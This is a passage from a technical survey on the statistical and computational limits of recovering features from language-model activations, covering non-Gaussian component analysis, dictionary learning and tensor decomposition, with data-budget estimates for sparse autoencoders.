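A local search such as gradient descent has the opposite problem, because the signal is very weak at a random starting direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/64. Along a random guess, the difference in the moment of order s shrinks by a factor of 64ˢ, which is 262,144 for s = 3 and 281 trillion for s = 8. The signal is easy to detect only when the guess is already close to v.

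The standard efficient method avoids guessing. It multiplies the coordinates of each data point together s at a time and averages the products over the data, which gives a table with dˢ entries. The hidden direction adds a regular pattern to this table, with the entry for coordinates i, j, ... proportional to v_i v_j ..., and each entry also has random error of about 1/√n. Recovering v from such a table is a problem called tensor PCA. Lou, Bresler and Pananjady (2025), in *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs*, give the signal strengths at which exhaustive search and the known efficient algorithms start to recover the pattern. Translated into numbers of data points, these are roughly

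n ≈ d/δ² for exhaustive search, and n ≈ d^(s/2)/δ² for efficient algorithms.

δ is the difference between the moments of order s, divided by √(s!) so that different orders are comparable. The translation is approximate because the errors in the table are not exactly independent. Other results have the same form. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), no test of any kind works reliably when n is below about d/(8χ²), where χ² is the sum of δ² over all orders.

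The table below applies the formula for efficient algorithms to d = 4,096, with δ = 1 and constant factors left out. Setting δ = 1 is optimistic, since δ is about 0.41 for the two-valued variable above and 0.22 for the three-valued one. Exhaustive search would need about 4,096 activations in every row. The budgets come from real training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained some SAEs on 50 million activations, *Beyond Token Scale* used a billion, and Google's public Gemma Scope collection used up to 16 billion.

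| First moment that differs (s) | Activations needed by efficient methods | 50 million | 1 billion | 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 262,000 | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 4 | 17 million | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 6 | 69 billion | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| 8 | 280 trillion | Too few | Too few | Too few |

The budget of 16 billion is for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the requirement for s = 6 falls to 12 billion, which is within the budget. Wein notes that statistical-computational gaps tend not to occur when the data grow without limit and the dimension stays fixed. That holds here too, since every data requirement in the table is finite. But 280 trillion activations would take 280,000 times as much text as *Beyond Token Scale* used. Memory is also an obstacle, because the table of products for s = 6 has about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Even an efficient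 algorithm may be impractical unless it can avoid writing that table out.

### Evidence for the moment barrier

The evidence that efficient algorithms need about d^(s/2) data points resembles the evidence for planted clique. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) proves that if A matches m moments, a statistical query algorithm needs either an exponential number of queries or at least one average accurate to about d^(−m/4). Averages over n data points are accurate to about 1/√n, so this accuracy takes about d^(m/2) data points. Earlier versions of the theorem also limited how far A could be from a Gaussian overall, but this one assumes only the matching moments. The sum-of-squares result of Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues has the same exponent as the table. With noticeably fewer than d^(s/2) data points,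 their relaxations cannot rule out a hidden direction even when the data are pure noise.

These bounds do not cover every fast method. If A takes only a few exact values, an algorithm from *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) finds v from about d data points, no matter how many moments match. However, it fails if the values contain even a little noise.

The low-degree method has a different weakness: it rejects any polynomial whose average changes little compared with its random variation, even though comparing the polynomial's value with a well-chosen threshold might still give a good test. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) proves the first bound against all such threshold tests, which need at least about d^(m/4) data points when A matches m moments. For d = 4,096 that is 8ᵐ, so the bound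 rules out these tests at a budget of a billion data points only if A matches at least ten moments.

The smaller exponent is not a flaw in their proof, because a fast test can succeed with only about d^(m/4) data points, apart from logarithmic factors, on a distribution they construct. This distribution matches m moments but very occasionally takes a value a little above d^(1/4). A data point with such a value is unusually long, so the test can find the hidden structure by measuring lengths.

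This exception helps an auditor looking for rare, strong features. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian vector with unit variance in each dimension averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A feature with 25 times the background's standard deviation in one dimension adds 625 to the squared length, which is almost seven of the squared length's standard deviations. A billion draws of pure noise would probably not include a vector that long.

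Some real activations are extremely long for reasons unrelated to any rare concept, and builders of SAEs may discard them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, filters out very long activations but doesn't give the exact cut-off, so the paper tries 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. The vector in the example is only about 7% longer than usual, so none of these filters would remove it, but ordinary variation in length could hide it.

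### Why rare features are easier to find

A feature that is usually absent and never negative makes the distribution along its direction lopsided. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, always with the same strength, and accounts for a fraction f of the variance along its own direction. Treat the rest of the variance as Gaussian, which is reasonable if it comes from many other features. The skewness, which is the third moment after centring and rescaling the variable to variance 1, is then

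f^(3/2) × (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)),

or about f^(3/2)/√p when p is small. Rarity therefore increases the skewness. If the feature's strength varies from one input to another, that increases it further. Since the third moment already differs from a Gaussian's, s = 3, and an efficient method needs about 6p·d^(3/2)/f³ activations.

The next table applies these formulas to invented features in a whitened layer with d = 4,096. The last feature has no skewness, so its figures use the fourth moment. All figures omit constant factors. Exhaustive search may need fewer activations than shown because it can use every moment at once.

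| Present on (p) | Share of variance (f) | Skewness | Exhaustive search | Efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of inputs | 10% | 1.0 | 25,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1% of inputs | 1% | 0.03 | 25 million | 1.6 billion |
| 0.1% of inputs | 0.1% | 0.001 | 25 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 10% of inputs | 10% | 0.08 | 3.5 million | 220 million |
| 50% of inputs | 10% | 0 | 250 million | 1 trillion |

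A rare feature with a tenth of the variance along its direction is easy to find with any realistic budget. Extremely rare features become hard to find, but only because the data contain too few examples of them.

A feature's share of variance, f, matters much more than its frequency, p, because the number of activations needed grows as 1/f³. With a billion activations and p = 0.1%, efficient methods should find features with f above about 1.2%, and exhaustive search should find those with f above about 0.3%. Features between these two values should therefore be identifiable in principle but out of reach of efficient methods.

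Superposition can lower f into that range. If m equally strong features point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, each accounts for about d/(m + d) of the variance along its own direction, because the other features add variance there too. With 4,096 dimensions, f falls to 1.2% at around 340,000 features. The largest Gemma Scope SAEs have about a million columns, although nobody knows whether the networks have that many features.

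Dense features are harder to find than rare ones. The last row of the table describes a feature present on half of all inputs, which might encode a yes-or-no property such as whether a text is formal. Its distribution is symmetric, so the third moment does not help find it, and the fourth differs only slightly from a Gaussian's. By these estimates, a billion activations are enough to identify the feature, but efficient methods would need a thousand times as many.

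A feature can also be balanced in sign, with positive strengths for one concept and negative strengths for its opposite. If the feature is rare, its fourth moment is large, which makes it detectable. The fourth moment falls as the feature becomes more common, and it matches the Gaussian value when the frequency is exactly one-third and the strengths are equal in both directions. This is the three-valued variable from earlier, with s = 6. A real feature would have exactly this frequency only by coincidence, but one that comes close would still have a very small signal in its fourth moment.

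These figures for balanced features depend heavily on not knowing the background. A feature present on half of all inputs splits the activations into two equal clusters. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models*, study equal-sized clusters whose random variation is the same in every direction. They report no significant gap between fast and exhaustive methods once the amount of data exceeds a fixed power of the dimension and the number of clusters. They also note that a further gap, not caused by high dimension, appears when the variation differs between directions in an unknown way. An auditor faces the second case, because the variation around any one feature comes from the other features the auditor hasn't yet found.

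### Continuous learning with errors

For one family of shapes, the evidence of hardness comes from cryptography instead of from the failure of particular kinds of algorithm. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, start from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving random linear equations whose answers contain small errors. Many encryption schemes rely on LWE being hard. In the continuous version, the searcher receives pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions and

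z = γ⟨y, w⟩ + noise (mod 1).

The secret w is a vector of length one, ⟨y, w⟩ is the projection of y onto it, and γ is a known number. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so z runs from 0 to 1 γ times for each unit of distance y moves along w. The task is to find w, or just to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

Keeping only the vectors y for which z is close to 0 turns this problem into non-Gaussian component analysis. These vectors lie in thin layers perpendicular to w, evenly spaced about 1/γ apart, which Bruna and colleagues call Gaussian pancakes. Projecting the data onto w makes the layers obvious. The data are exactly Gaussian in directions perpendicular to w, and the layers blur together in projections onto most other directions.

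Bruna and colleagues prove that if γ is at least 2√d, and the noise is not too small, an efficient algorithm for either task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Because the quantum algorithm would work on every lattice, this is stronger evidence than a reduction from planted clique, which assumes that random instances are hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from LWE, which also links the problem to lattice problems for non-quantum algorithms. All of this evidence depends on the lattice problems being hard.

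The condition on γ is close to the best possible, because the problem gets easier as the layers move apart. Bruna and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that computes the covariance of the data and runs in about exp(γ²) time, which is fast when γ is small. For d = 4,096, though, the theorem requires γ = 128, and exp(128²) has more than 7,000 digits. If the lattice assumption holds, no auditor could collect enough data to close this gap, unlike the one for s = 4.

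At γ = 128 the layers are about 2% of a standard deviation apart. A feature like this would give information only through which of many narrow bands its value fell into, not through its overall size or sign. To use it, a later network layer would have to separate values that close together. The usual picture of a feature, in which a larger projection means more of the concept is present, gives no reason to expect this. Someone could still choose such a distribution to hide a direction.

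The lattice evidence doesn't automatically extend to other shapes. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues note that the known reductions are tailored to particular mixtures of Gaussians, and that for other choices of A the evidence consists of bounds on restricted families of algorithms. Weak or balanced features are more plausible in a trained network than Gaussian pancakes, but the evidence that they are hard to find is weaker. With enough additional data, efficient methods could find either kind.

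## Learning a whole dictionary: proved successes and predicted failures

In non-Gaussian component analysis, the task is to find one direction hidden in Gaussian noise. Dictionary learning requires recovering all the features, and the part of an activation not due to a given feature comes from the others. There are more unknowns, but an algorithm can exploit the structure of this background.

The difficulty depends mainly on k, the number of features present in each activation, and n, the number of activations. Suppose the dictionary has at most a fixed multiple of d features and they occur in random combinations. Efficient algorithms can then recover the dictionary for almost every k at which the activations determine it, provided n is a large enough power of d. When there are only a few activations per feature, or when features occur together in arbitrary patterns, the activations may determine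 a dictionary that no efficient algorithm can recover. The evidence that these cases are hard is much weaker than the evidence that planted clique is hard.

### When sparse activations determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough activations that each combine at most k features determine any dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the activations with at most k features each must have the same columns up to order and scale.

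The proof is short for k = 1. It uses one activation for each feature, and the other dictionary must represent each activation with a single column. If two activations shared a column, they would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The columns therefore match one to one.

For larger k, activations that contain the same k features fill a k-dimensional subspace. The other dictionary has only "m choose k" sets of k columns, so if enough activations come from one set of features, at least k of them must share one of these sets. Those k activations span the subspace, so the columns in the shared set span it too. Once this holds for every set of k features, the overlaps between subspaces determine the individual columns.

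When feature strengths are random, Hillar and Sommer's argument requires k + 1 activations from every possible set of k features. For a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features with 10 present at a time, that is about 3 × 10³⁴ activations.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the columns is proportional to the noise. They also showed that the activations need not cover every set of features. As few as m sets can be enough, although each set still needs an enormous number of activations.

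Their theorem also applies when someone overestimates the number of features, as an SAE's designer easily could. If each feature belongs to r of the sets and a dictionary with m′ columns fits the data, the dictionary must contain at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the m true features. With m = 10,000 and r = 10, a dictionary with 500 extra columns must contain at least 5,500 true features, but with 1,200 extra columns the theorem no longer guarantees any. There is also no known efficient way to check in general that a proposed dictionary is unique, since even deciding whether a matrix satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard.

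Far fewer activations are enough if the features occur at random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that about d log d activations determine both a square dictionary (m = d) and the feature coefficients. For d = 4,096, that is about 34,000 activations, leaving out constant factors. When features are very sparse, no method can do much better, because each feature has to appear at least once.

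*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) gives a comparable result for dictionaries with more features than dimensions. A number of activations polynomial in d is enough, even when k is almost as large as d. The proof relies on a test for a single candidate direction. Suppose every feature that is present has strength +1 or −1, and the directions are nearly perpendicular in a suitable sense. Projecting the activations onto a true feature's direction then gives values close to 0, +1 or −1, while projecting them onto a direction far from every feature gives intermediate values often enough to detect.

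The test is fast, but an exhaustive search for the dictionary applies it to a fine grid of directions, which takes time exponential in d. An auditor could therefore check a proposed feature quickly without a fast way to propose it.

The theorem requires every three features to occur together at least occasionally. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan construct data in which every pair of features occurs together but which still do not determine the dictionary. The false directions in their example respond at half strength to each of several features, so projecting the data onto them also gives 0, +1 or −1.

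Noise sets another minimum on the number of activations needed. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, proved that in the worst case no method, however slow, can reduce the total squared error over all columns below about m²/(SNR × n), where SNR is the variance of a feature's strength divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. The average error per column is at least about m/(SNR × n), so the number of activations must grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

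### Pairs of activations that share a feature

If the n activations are the columns of a matrix H, then H = DX, where each row of X lists one feature's strengths across all the activations. If D is square and invertible, every row of X is a weighted sum of the rows of H. Most weighted sums mix several features and are nonzero wherever any of them is present. The sparsest sums are the rows of X.

Spielman and colleagues used this observation to build the first polynomial-time algorithm proved to recover the dictionary. Minimising the number of nonzero entries directly is too hard, so they choose weights w to minimise the sum of absolute values, ‖wᵀH‖₁. To exclude w = 0, they require rᵀw = 1, where r is the sum of two activations. If those two activations share one feature with the same sign, that feature is about twice as strong in r as the others, and the optimisation tends to single it out.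 Each problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and solving it for many pairs of activations yields all the rows.

The algorithm exactly recovers D when k is at most about √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096. The proof needs about d² log² d activations, or 1.2 billion for that d, although Spielman and colleagues conjecture that about d log d would be enough.

They also proved that algorithms of this style fail once k reaches about √(d log d), because a mixture of all the features in r competes with the single features. When k² exceeds d, a typical activation contains several members of the mixture. Their random signs partly cancel, so the mixture has a lower total than any single feature.

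A square dictionary has no superposition. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, handle the case of more features than dimensions (m > d), again by looking for activations that share a feature. They assume that the inner product of any two feature directions is at most μ/√d, where μ is small, that a feature's strength when present averages zero but is never close to zero, and that the sets of features present are close to random. When every strength is +1 or −1, their algorithm works as follows.

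1. *Compare every pair of activations.* If two activations share a feature, that feature adds +1 or −1 to their inner product. The other k² or so combinations of features each add a small amount of random sign. The algorithm links two activations if their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.

2. *Work out which links involve the same feature.* Activation u might be linked to v because both are in French and to w because both contain a false statement. To check whether all three share a feature, the algorithm counts the other activations linked to all of them. If they do share one, most activations containing that feature will be linked to all three. If they don't, an activation has to match them through different features, which rarely happens when k is below about m^(2/5).

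3. *Collect one cluster per feature.* Starting from a linked pair u and v, the algorithm gathers every w that passes the check. If u and v share exactly one feature, the result is the set of all activations containing it. If they share two, the set is larger and includes another cluster completely, so the algorithm discards it. Each activation ends up in k clusters.

4. *Average.* Within a cluster, the signs of the inner products reveal which activations have the feature at +1 and which at −1. The algorithm averages those of one sign. The other features cancel, leaving the direction of the shared one.

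A final stage alternates between estimating the strengths and improving the dictionary, and converges quickly because it starts close to the answer.

The first step explains why this method also stops working near √d. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/64. If 8 features are present, the 64 unwanted terms add up to about 8/64, or 0.125, so the threshold of 1/2 is four standard deviations away. With 64 features present, the unwanted terms add up to about 1, which is as much as a shared feature contributes, so the links are useless. Checks on larger groups of activations can raise the m^(2/5) limit in the second step almost to √m, but they don't raise the √d limit.

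For a hypothetical dictionary with m = 16,384, d = 4,096 and k = 8, the formulas give about 50 million activations and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, ignoring constant factors. A modern AI chip performs that many operations in a few hours. The algorithm is therefore close to practical when its assumptions hold, but it allows only a few features per activation at this dimension.

### Beyond √d active features

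The √d limit came from the methods, though it had looked like a natural barrier because two quite different methods both stopped there. For square dictionaries, *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) cites a 2015 algorithm by Sun and colleagues that provably works for k up to a fixed fraction of d.

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, passed the barrier for dictionaries with more features than dimensions. For each direction u, they consider the average over all activations of

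⟨h, u⟩^q

where q is a large even number. Along a feature's direction the projection is usually small and occasionally large, and a high power exaggerates the large values. The average therefore peaks near the columns of D. This is a form of tensor decomposition, which has its own limit on the number of features.

The peaks are hard to find by local search. When many features are present at once, the average also contains an error term, which is much larger than the signal in a typical direction and can create false peaks where gradient ascent would stop. Barak and colleagues instead use sum-of-squares, the hierarchy of convex problems that also supplies lower bounds for planted clique. Their algorithm works because the relaxation tolerates an error of this size.

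For m proportional to d, the running time is m raised to a constant times log m/log(m/k). With m = 16,384, this ratio is 1.75 for k = 64, 3.5 for k = 1,024 and 7 for k = 4,096. If k grows like a fixed power of m below 1, such as m^0.9, the ratio stays fixed and the running time is polynomial. If k is a fixed fraction of m, the running time is quasi-polynomial, m^O(log m). The algorithm recovers each column only approximately, but a faster local method can start from its answer. Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient only in the theoretical sense.

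*Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) later improved the decomposition step. As Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan explain, the two results together give a polynomial-time algorithm for k almost as large as d, as long as the dictionary doesn't stretch any vector by more than a constant factor. That condition limits m to a fixed multiple of d. If m/d grows like a small power of d, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's own algorithm runs in polynomial time for k up to about d^(2/3).

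The table compares these results for features that occur in random combinations, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Number of features | Largest k | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | m = d | √d | Polynomial |
| Sun and colleagues, cited by Wu and Yu | m = d | A fraction of d | Polynomial |
| Arora and colleagues | More than d | √d | Polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues | A multiple of d | Any power of d below 1 | Polynomial |
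| Barak and colleagues | A multiple of d | A fraction of d | Quasi-polynomial |
| Ma, Shi and Steurer, with Barak and colleagues | A multiple of d | Almost d | Polynomial |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | Slightly faster growth than d | d^(2/3) | Polynomial |

At d = 4,096, √d is 64 and d^(2/3) is 256. When m grows faster than d, there may be a gap between d^(2/3) and d. The sum-of-squares methods still work in that range in quasi-polynomial time, so the gap in running time would be no wider than the one for planted clique.

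### Worst-case hardness and low-degree bounds

Dictionary learning is NP-hard, but we can infer little about these cases from the proof. In *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, Tillmann (2014) studies the problem of factoring an arbitrary matrix H as DX with as few nonzero strengths in X as possible. Even for square dictionaries, an efficient algorithm for this problem would imply P = NP. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, finding an invertible matrix B that makes BM as sparse as possible for a given matrix M. The two problems are the same when H = M, with D = B⁻¹ and X = BM.

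Tillmann also shows that no efficient algorithm can always get within a large factor of the smallest possible number of nonzero strengths, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The assumption that some problems in NP have no such algorithm is stronger than P ≠ NP, but Tillmann says it is also firmly believed.

The hard matrices in the proof encode graphs and were not generated from a hidden dictionary. Their sparsest explanation need not be unique or much sparser than the alternatives. When activations are instead generated from a dictionary with random sparse strengths, the algorithms of Spielman and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues solve almost every case in the same square, noiseless setting. Tillmann leaves open the complexity of the version with noise and of the version that penalises absolute strengths, as SAEs often do.

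No low-degree or statistical query lower bound appears to be known for recovering a whole dictionary from typical data. The closest result is in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021), which gives low-degree bounds for finding one sparse vector hidden in an otherwise random subspace. Several dictionary-learning algorithms use this step repeatedly, including Spielman and colleagues' search for sparse rows.

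That problem is a case of non-Gaussian component analysis in which the fourth moment reveals the hidden direction. For a square dictionary, the bound corresponds to about k² activations. When k is below √d, this is less than the d log d needed for uniqueness, so the bound creates no gap in the amount of data. A gap could open once k is far enough above √d for k² to exceed d log d. With d = 4,096 and k = 400, for example, the bound is about 160,000 activations, compared with 34,000 for uniqueness.

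But the bound may not apply to dictionary learning, where every row is sparse. In the hidden-vector problem, only one row is sparse and the rest are Gaussian noise. An algorithm that recovers all the features together might use the sparsity of the other rows and need less data.

### A predicted gap when activations are scarce

Physicists have predicted a gap for the whole problem. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2013), in *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning*, study the limit in which everything grows in proportion to the number of features:

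d = αm, k = ρm, n = πm.

Here π is the number of activations per feature. The entries of D are independent Gaussian numbers, and so are the strengths of the features present. The searcher knows these distributions, and in the simplest case there is no noise.

Counting unknowns gives a lower limit on π. Each activation supplies d numbers, so the data supply nd equations. The unknowns are the dm entries of the dictionary and the k nonzero strengths in each activation, or dm + nk in total. Exact recovery needs at least as many equations as unknowns:

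nd > dm + nk.

Dividing by m² gives πα > α + πρ, and therefore

π > π* = α/(α − ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, π* is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. For a layer with d = 4,096, this means 8,192 features, about 819 of them present at a time, and 10,240 activations. Those activations give 41.9 million equations. The unknowns also total 41.9 million, with 33.6 million dictionary entries and 8.4 million strengths. If k were as large as d, each new activation would add at least as many unknowns as equations, and no amount of data would be enough.

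Counting shows only that recovery is impossible below π*. Krzakala and colleagues predict that, with unlimited computation, recovery becomes possible as soon as π exceeds π*. Their calculation also gives a second threshold, πˢ, so the diagram has three regions. Recovery is impossible below π*, intractable between π* and πˢ, and "perhaps-tractable" above πˢ.

The second threshold comes from a function Φ of the error in the dictionary and the error in the strengths. The highest point of Φ gives the error of the best possible estimate. Above π*, that point is at zero error. Between π* and πˢ, Φ also has a second, lower peak at large error. Krzakala and colleagues show that their message-passing algorithm in effect climbs Φ starting from a large error, so it stops at the lower peak. They expect local sampling methods to stop there too. At πˢ the lower peak disappears, and the algorithm can reach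 zero error.

Starting with a rough copy of the dictionary can lower πˢ considerably, but it leaves π* unchanged because the exact entries are still unknown. Krzakala and colleagues call this version of the problem blind calibration. In their simulations with a little noise, the algorithm came close to the predicted accuracy when it started from dictionaries with errors of about 1% and 10%. With no starting copy, it did not work at the sizes they could test, and they write that they cannot yet solve dictionary learning efficiently.

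Noise can also remove this kind of gap. With moderate noise, the error still jumps at a threshold, but with enough noise, it falls gradually as the data increase, and Φ no longer has two competing peaks.

### How reliable the phase diagram is

The calculation uses the replica method, which replaces the average of a logarithm with averages of whole-number powers and then extends the result to powers close to zero. This extension has no general justification. Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) call their predictions conjectures in a longer version of the analysis, *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*. In their favour, a separate method from physics gives identical formulas, and mathematicians later proved some similar predictions for other problems.

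The agreement between methods was misleading. In 2022, Maillard, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, three of whom had also written the 2013 paper, reported that the earlier analyses are not exact even for infinitely large systems. When the number of features grows with the dimension, the entries of the product DX have correlations that the earlier formulas leave out. The lower limit π* still holds because it comes from counting equations, but the location of πˢ does not have the same support.

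Kabashima and colleagues also note that the algorithm makes no progress if it starts with no information about the dictionary, because nothing distinguishes one column from another. Their analysis therefore assumes a tiny amount of initial information about the true dictionary, which in practice an algorithm would have to find.

The moment calculation for non-Gaussian component analysis suggests that this could take much more data. In the example with 8,192 features, each feature accounts for about a third of the variance along its own direction, and the fourth moment is the first to differ from a Gaussian's. By that formula, efficient methods need about 45 million activations, thousands of times more than the counting limit of 10,240. This estimate may be too high because the formula treats all the other features as noise. If it is roughly right, the hard range extends well beyond any fixed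 number of activations per feature.

### What this implies for billions of activations

SAE training sets are much larger than either figure. If a layer of Gemma-2-2B had a million features, Gemma Scope's largest budget of 16 billion activations would provide 16,000 for each. With d = 2,304 and 100 features present at a time, the counting limit is 1.05 activations per feature. If an SAE misses a common feature in such data, the gap that Krzakala and colleagues predicted is probably not the cause.

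Their model is also hard to compare directly with a language model because it assumes that a fixed fraction of all features is present in every activation. With a million features and ρ = 0.1, 100,000 features would be present at once, far more than 2,304 dimensions could separate. Real layers presumably have many more features than dimensions, with only a tiny fraction present at a time. The example with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 does not represent this case.

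The model also gives every feature the same frequency, so it doesn't cover very rare features, which can lack examples even when features activate many times on average.

The proved algorithms give more encouraging results for large data sets, but their assumptions don't fit language models well either. Several require a feature's strength to be positive or negative with equal probability, whereas SAEs usually assume that strengths are never negative. Barak and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to subtract one activation from another. Each feature is as likely to appear in the first activation as in the second, so its strength in the difference is symmetric around zero. But the difference contains up to twice as many features, which makes the data less sparse.

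The assumption that strengths are never close to zero is harder to remove. Arora and colleagues need it to recognise activations that share a feature, and Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan need it to test a candidate direction. If a concept can be present to any degree, weak occurrences look like interference from other features.

### Features that occur together

Nearly all of these algorithms also assume that features occur in close to random combinations, which is not true of text. For example, a passage about a court case is likely to contain many legal concepts at once, and some features are special cases of others.

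Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan study this problem with a semi-random model, in which a small share of the activations contain random sets of features and an adversary chooses the sets for the rest. Every activation is a sparse combination of the same dictionary columns, so in principle the adversary only adds information. The data determine the dictionary as long as they include enough random activations, however small their share of the total.

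The extra activations still cause algorithms that rely on averages over the whole data set to fail. If a group of features usually occurs together, the average can point along the sum of their directions, which looks like a feature but is not one. Sum-of-squares methods for dictionary learning also fail, because they start from averages that the adversary can distort.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm generates many candidates from small groups of activations and uses the projection test to reject the false ones. It finds the most frequent features first, then selects activations in which those features are less common, so that another feature becomes the most frequent. The procedure runs in polynomial time when k is below about √d.

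When each activation contains between √d and almost d features, exhaustive search still finds the dictionary from polynomially many activations, but no efficient algorithm is known. At d = 4,096, this range starts at around 64 features, or somewhat lower once logarithmic factors are included. A layer with dozens of features present at once could plausibly fall inside it.

Among proved results in dictionary learning, the gap between identifiability and efficient recovery is widest here. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan present this as an open question, but they offer no reduction or lower bound suggesting that it is hard. The √d barrier for random combinations looked similar in 2012, and better algorithms removed most of it within four years.

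## More features than dimensions: the limit for tensor decomposition

The limits near √d concern how many features are present in each activation. Another limit concerns the total number of features in the dictionary. It applies to methods that average products of activation coordinates into a table of numbers, called a tensor, and then search it for features. If the feature directions are random, efficient algorithms can extract about d^(3/2) features from averages of triple products, although those averages determine about d²/6. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features out of 2.8 million. But an auditor has the activations themselves and need not rely on the averages.

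### From averages to a tensor

Let a₁ to a_m be the columns of the dictionary D. Suppose for now that the feature strengths are independent and that we have shifted each one to average zero. Every coordinate of an activation is a sum over features, so the product of three coordinates contains a term for every choice of three features. A term that mixes different features averages to zero, because at least one strength appears in it only once. The terms that use the same feature three times survive, which leaves

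T = λ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + ... + λ_m a_m⊗a_m⊗a_m.

Here T is the d × d × d table of average triple products, a⊗a⊗a is the table of all products of three entries of a, and λ is the average cube of a feature's strength. Tensor decomposition means recovering the separate terms from T. A feature present at strength 1 on a small fraction p of inputs has λ close to p.

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives the version for any order t, using cumulants. These are averages of products of t coordinates, corrected for what lower-order averages explain. Gaussian noise has no cumulants above order 2, so it contributes nothing to T. A feature whose strength is symmetric around zero also contributes nothing to T, and normally first appears at order 4.

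Averages over pairs of coordinates are not enough to identify the features. Suppose d = 2 and two features with variance 1 point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their table of pairwise averages has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) give the same table, as does any other perpendicular pair. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, call this the rotation problem. Triple products remove the ambiguity. With λ = 1, the first pair of features gives a table with 1 at positions 111 and 222, while the second gives 0.71 at positions 111, 122, 212 and 221. All other entries in both tables are 0.

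A classical algorithm called simultaneous diagonalisation uses this extra information when m is at most d. It picks a random vector u and adds up the d layers of T, using the entries of u as weights. The resulting matrix is like the table of pairwise averages, but with each feature's weight multiplied by ⟨a, u⟩, where a is the feature. It then builds a second matrix in the same way from another random vector v, and multiplies the first matrix by the inverse of the second. The features are eigenvectors of the product, with eigenvalues ⟨a, u⟩/⟨a, v⟩. These eigenvalues almost certainly all differ, so ordinary linear algebra can separate the features.

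The method needs the features to be linearly independent, so it fails under superposition. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* avoids this by using a⊗a instead of a. These vectors have d² entries, so many more of them can be linearly independent. Recovering them by diagonalisation requires higher-order averages than T contains, so the algorithm computes a substitute for those averages that is consistent with T. For random directions, the substitute is accurate enough as long as m is below d^(3/2) by logarithmic factors.

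### How many features the averages determine

Reordering the three coordinates doesn't change their product, so T has only d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 distinct entries. Each feature contributes d unknowns, if we absorb its weight into its length. There are therefore at least as many equations as unknowns up to

m = (d + 1)(d + 2)/6,

or about d²/6. Counting alone doesn't prove that the solution is unique, but Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, showed that it gives the right answer. For almost every choice of fewer features than this, T has only one decomposition into that many terms. The only exception at order 3 is nine features in six dimensions, where there are two.

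Wang and Seigal cite a theorem that the full distribution of activations determines the dictionary, however many features it has, if the strengths are independent and non-Gaussian and no two features are parallel. The limit of d²/6 therefore comes from keeping only the triple products.

### Wein's theorem

Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, gave the first evidence that efficient algorithms cannot reach the limit set by counting. The theorem concerns the tensor

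T = (1 + δ) a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂ + ... + a_m⊗a_m⊗a_m,

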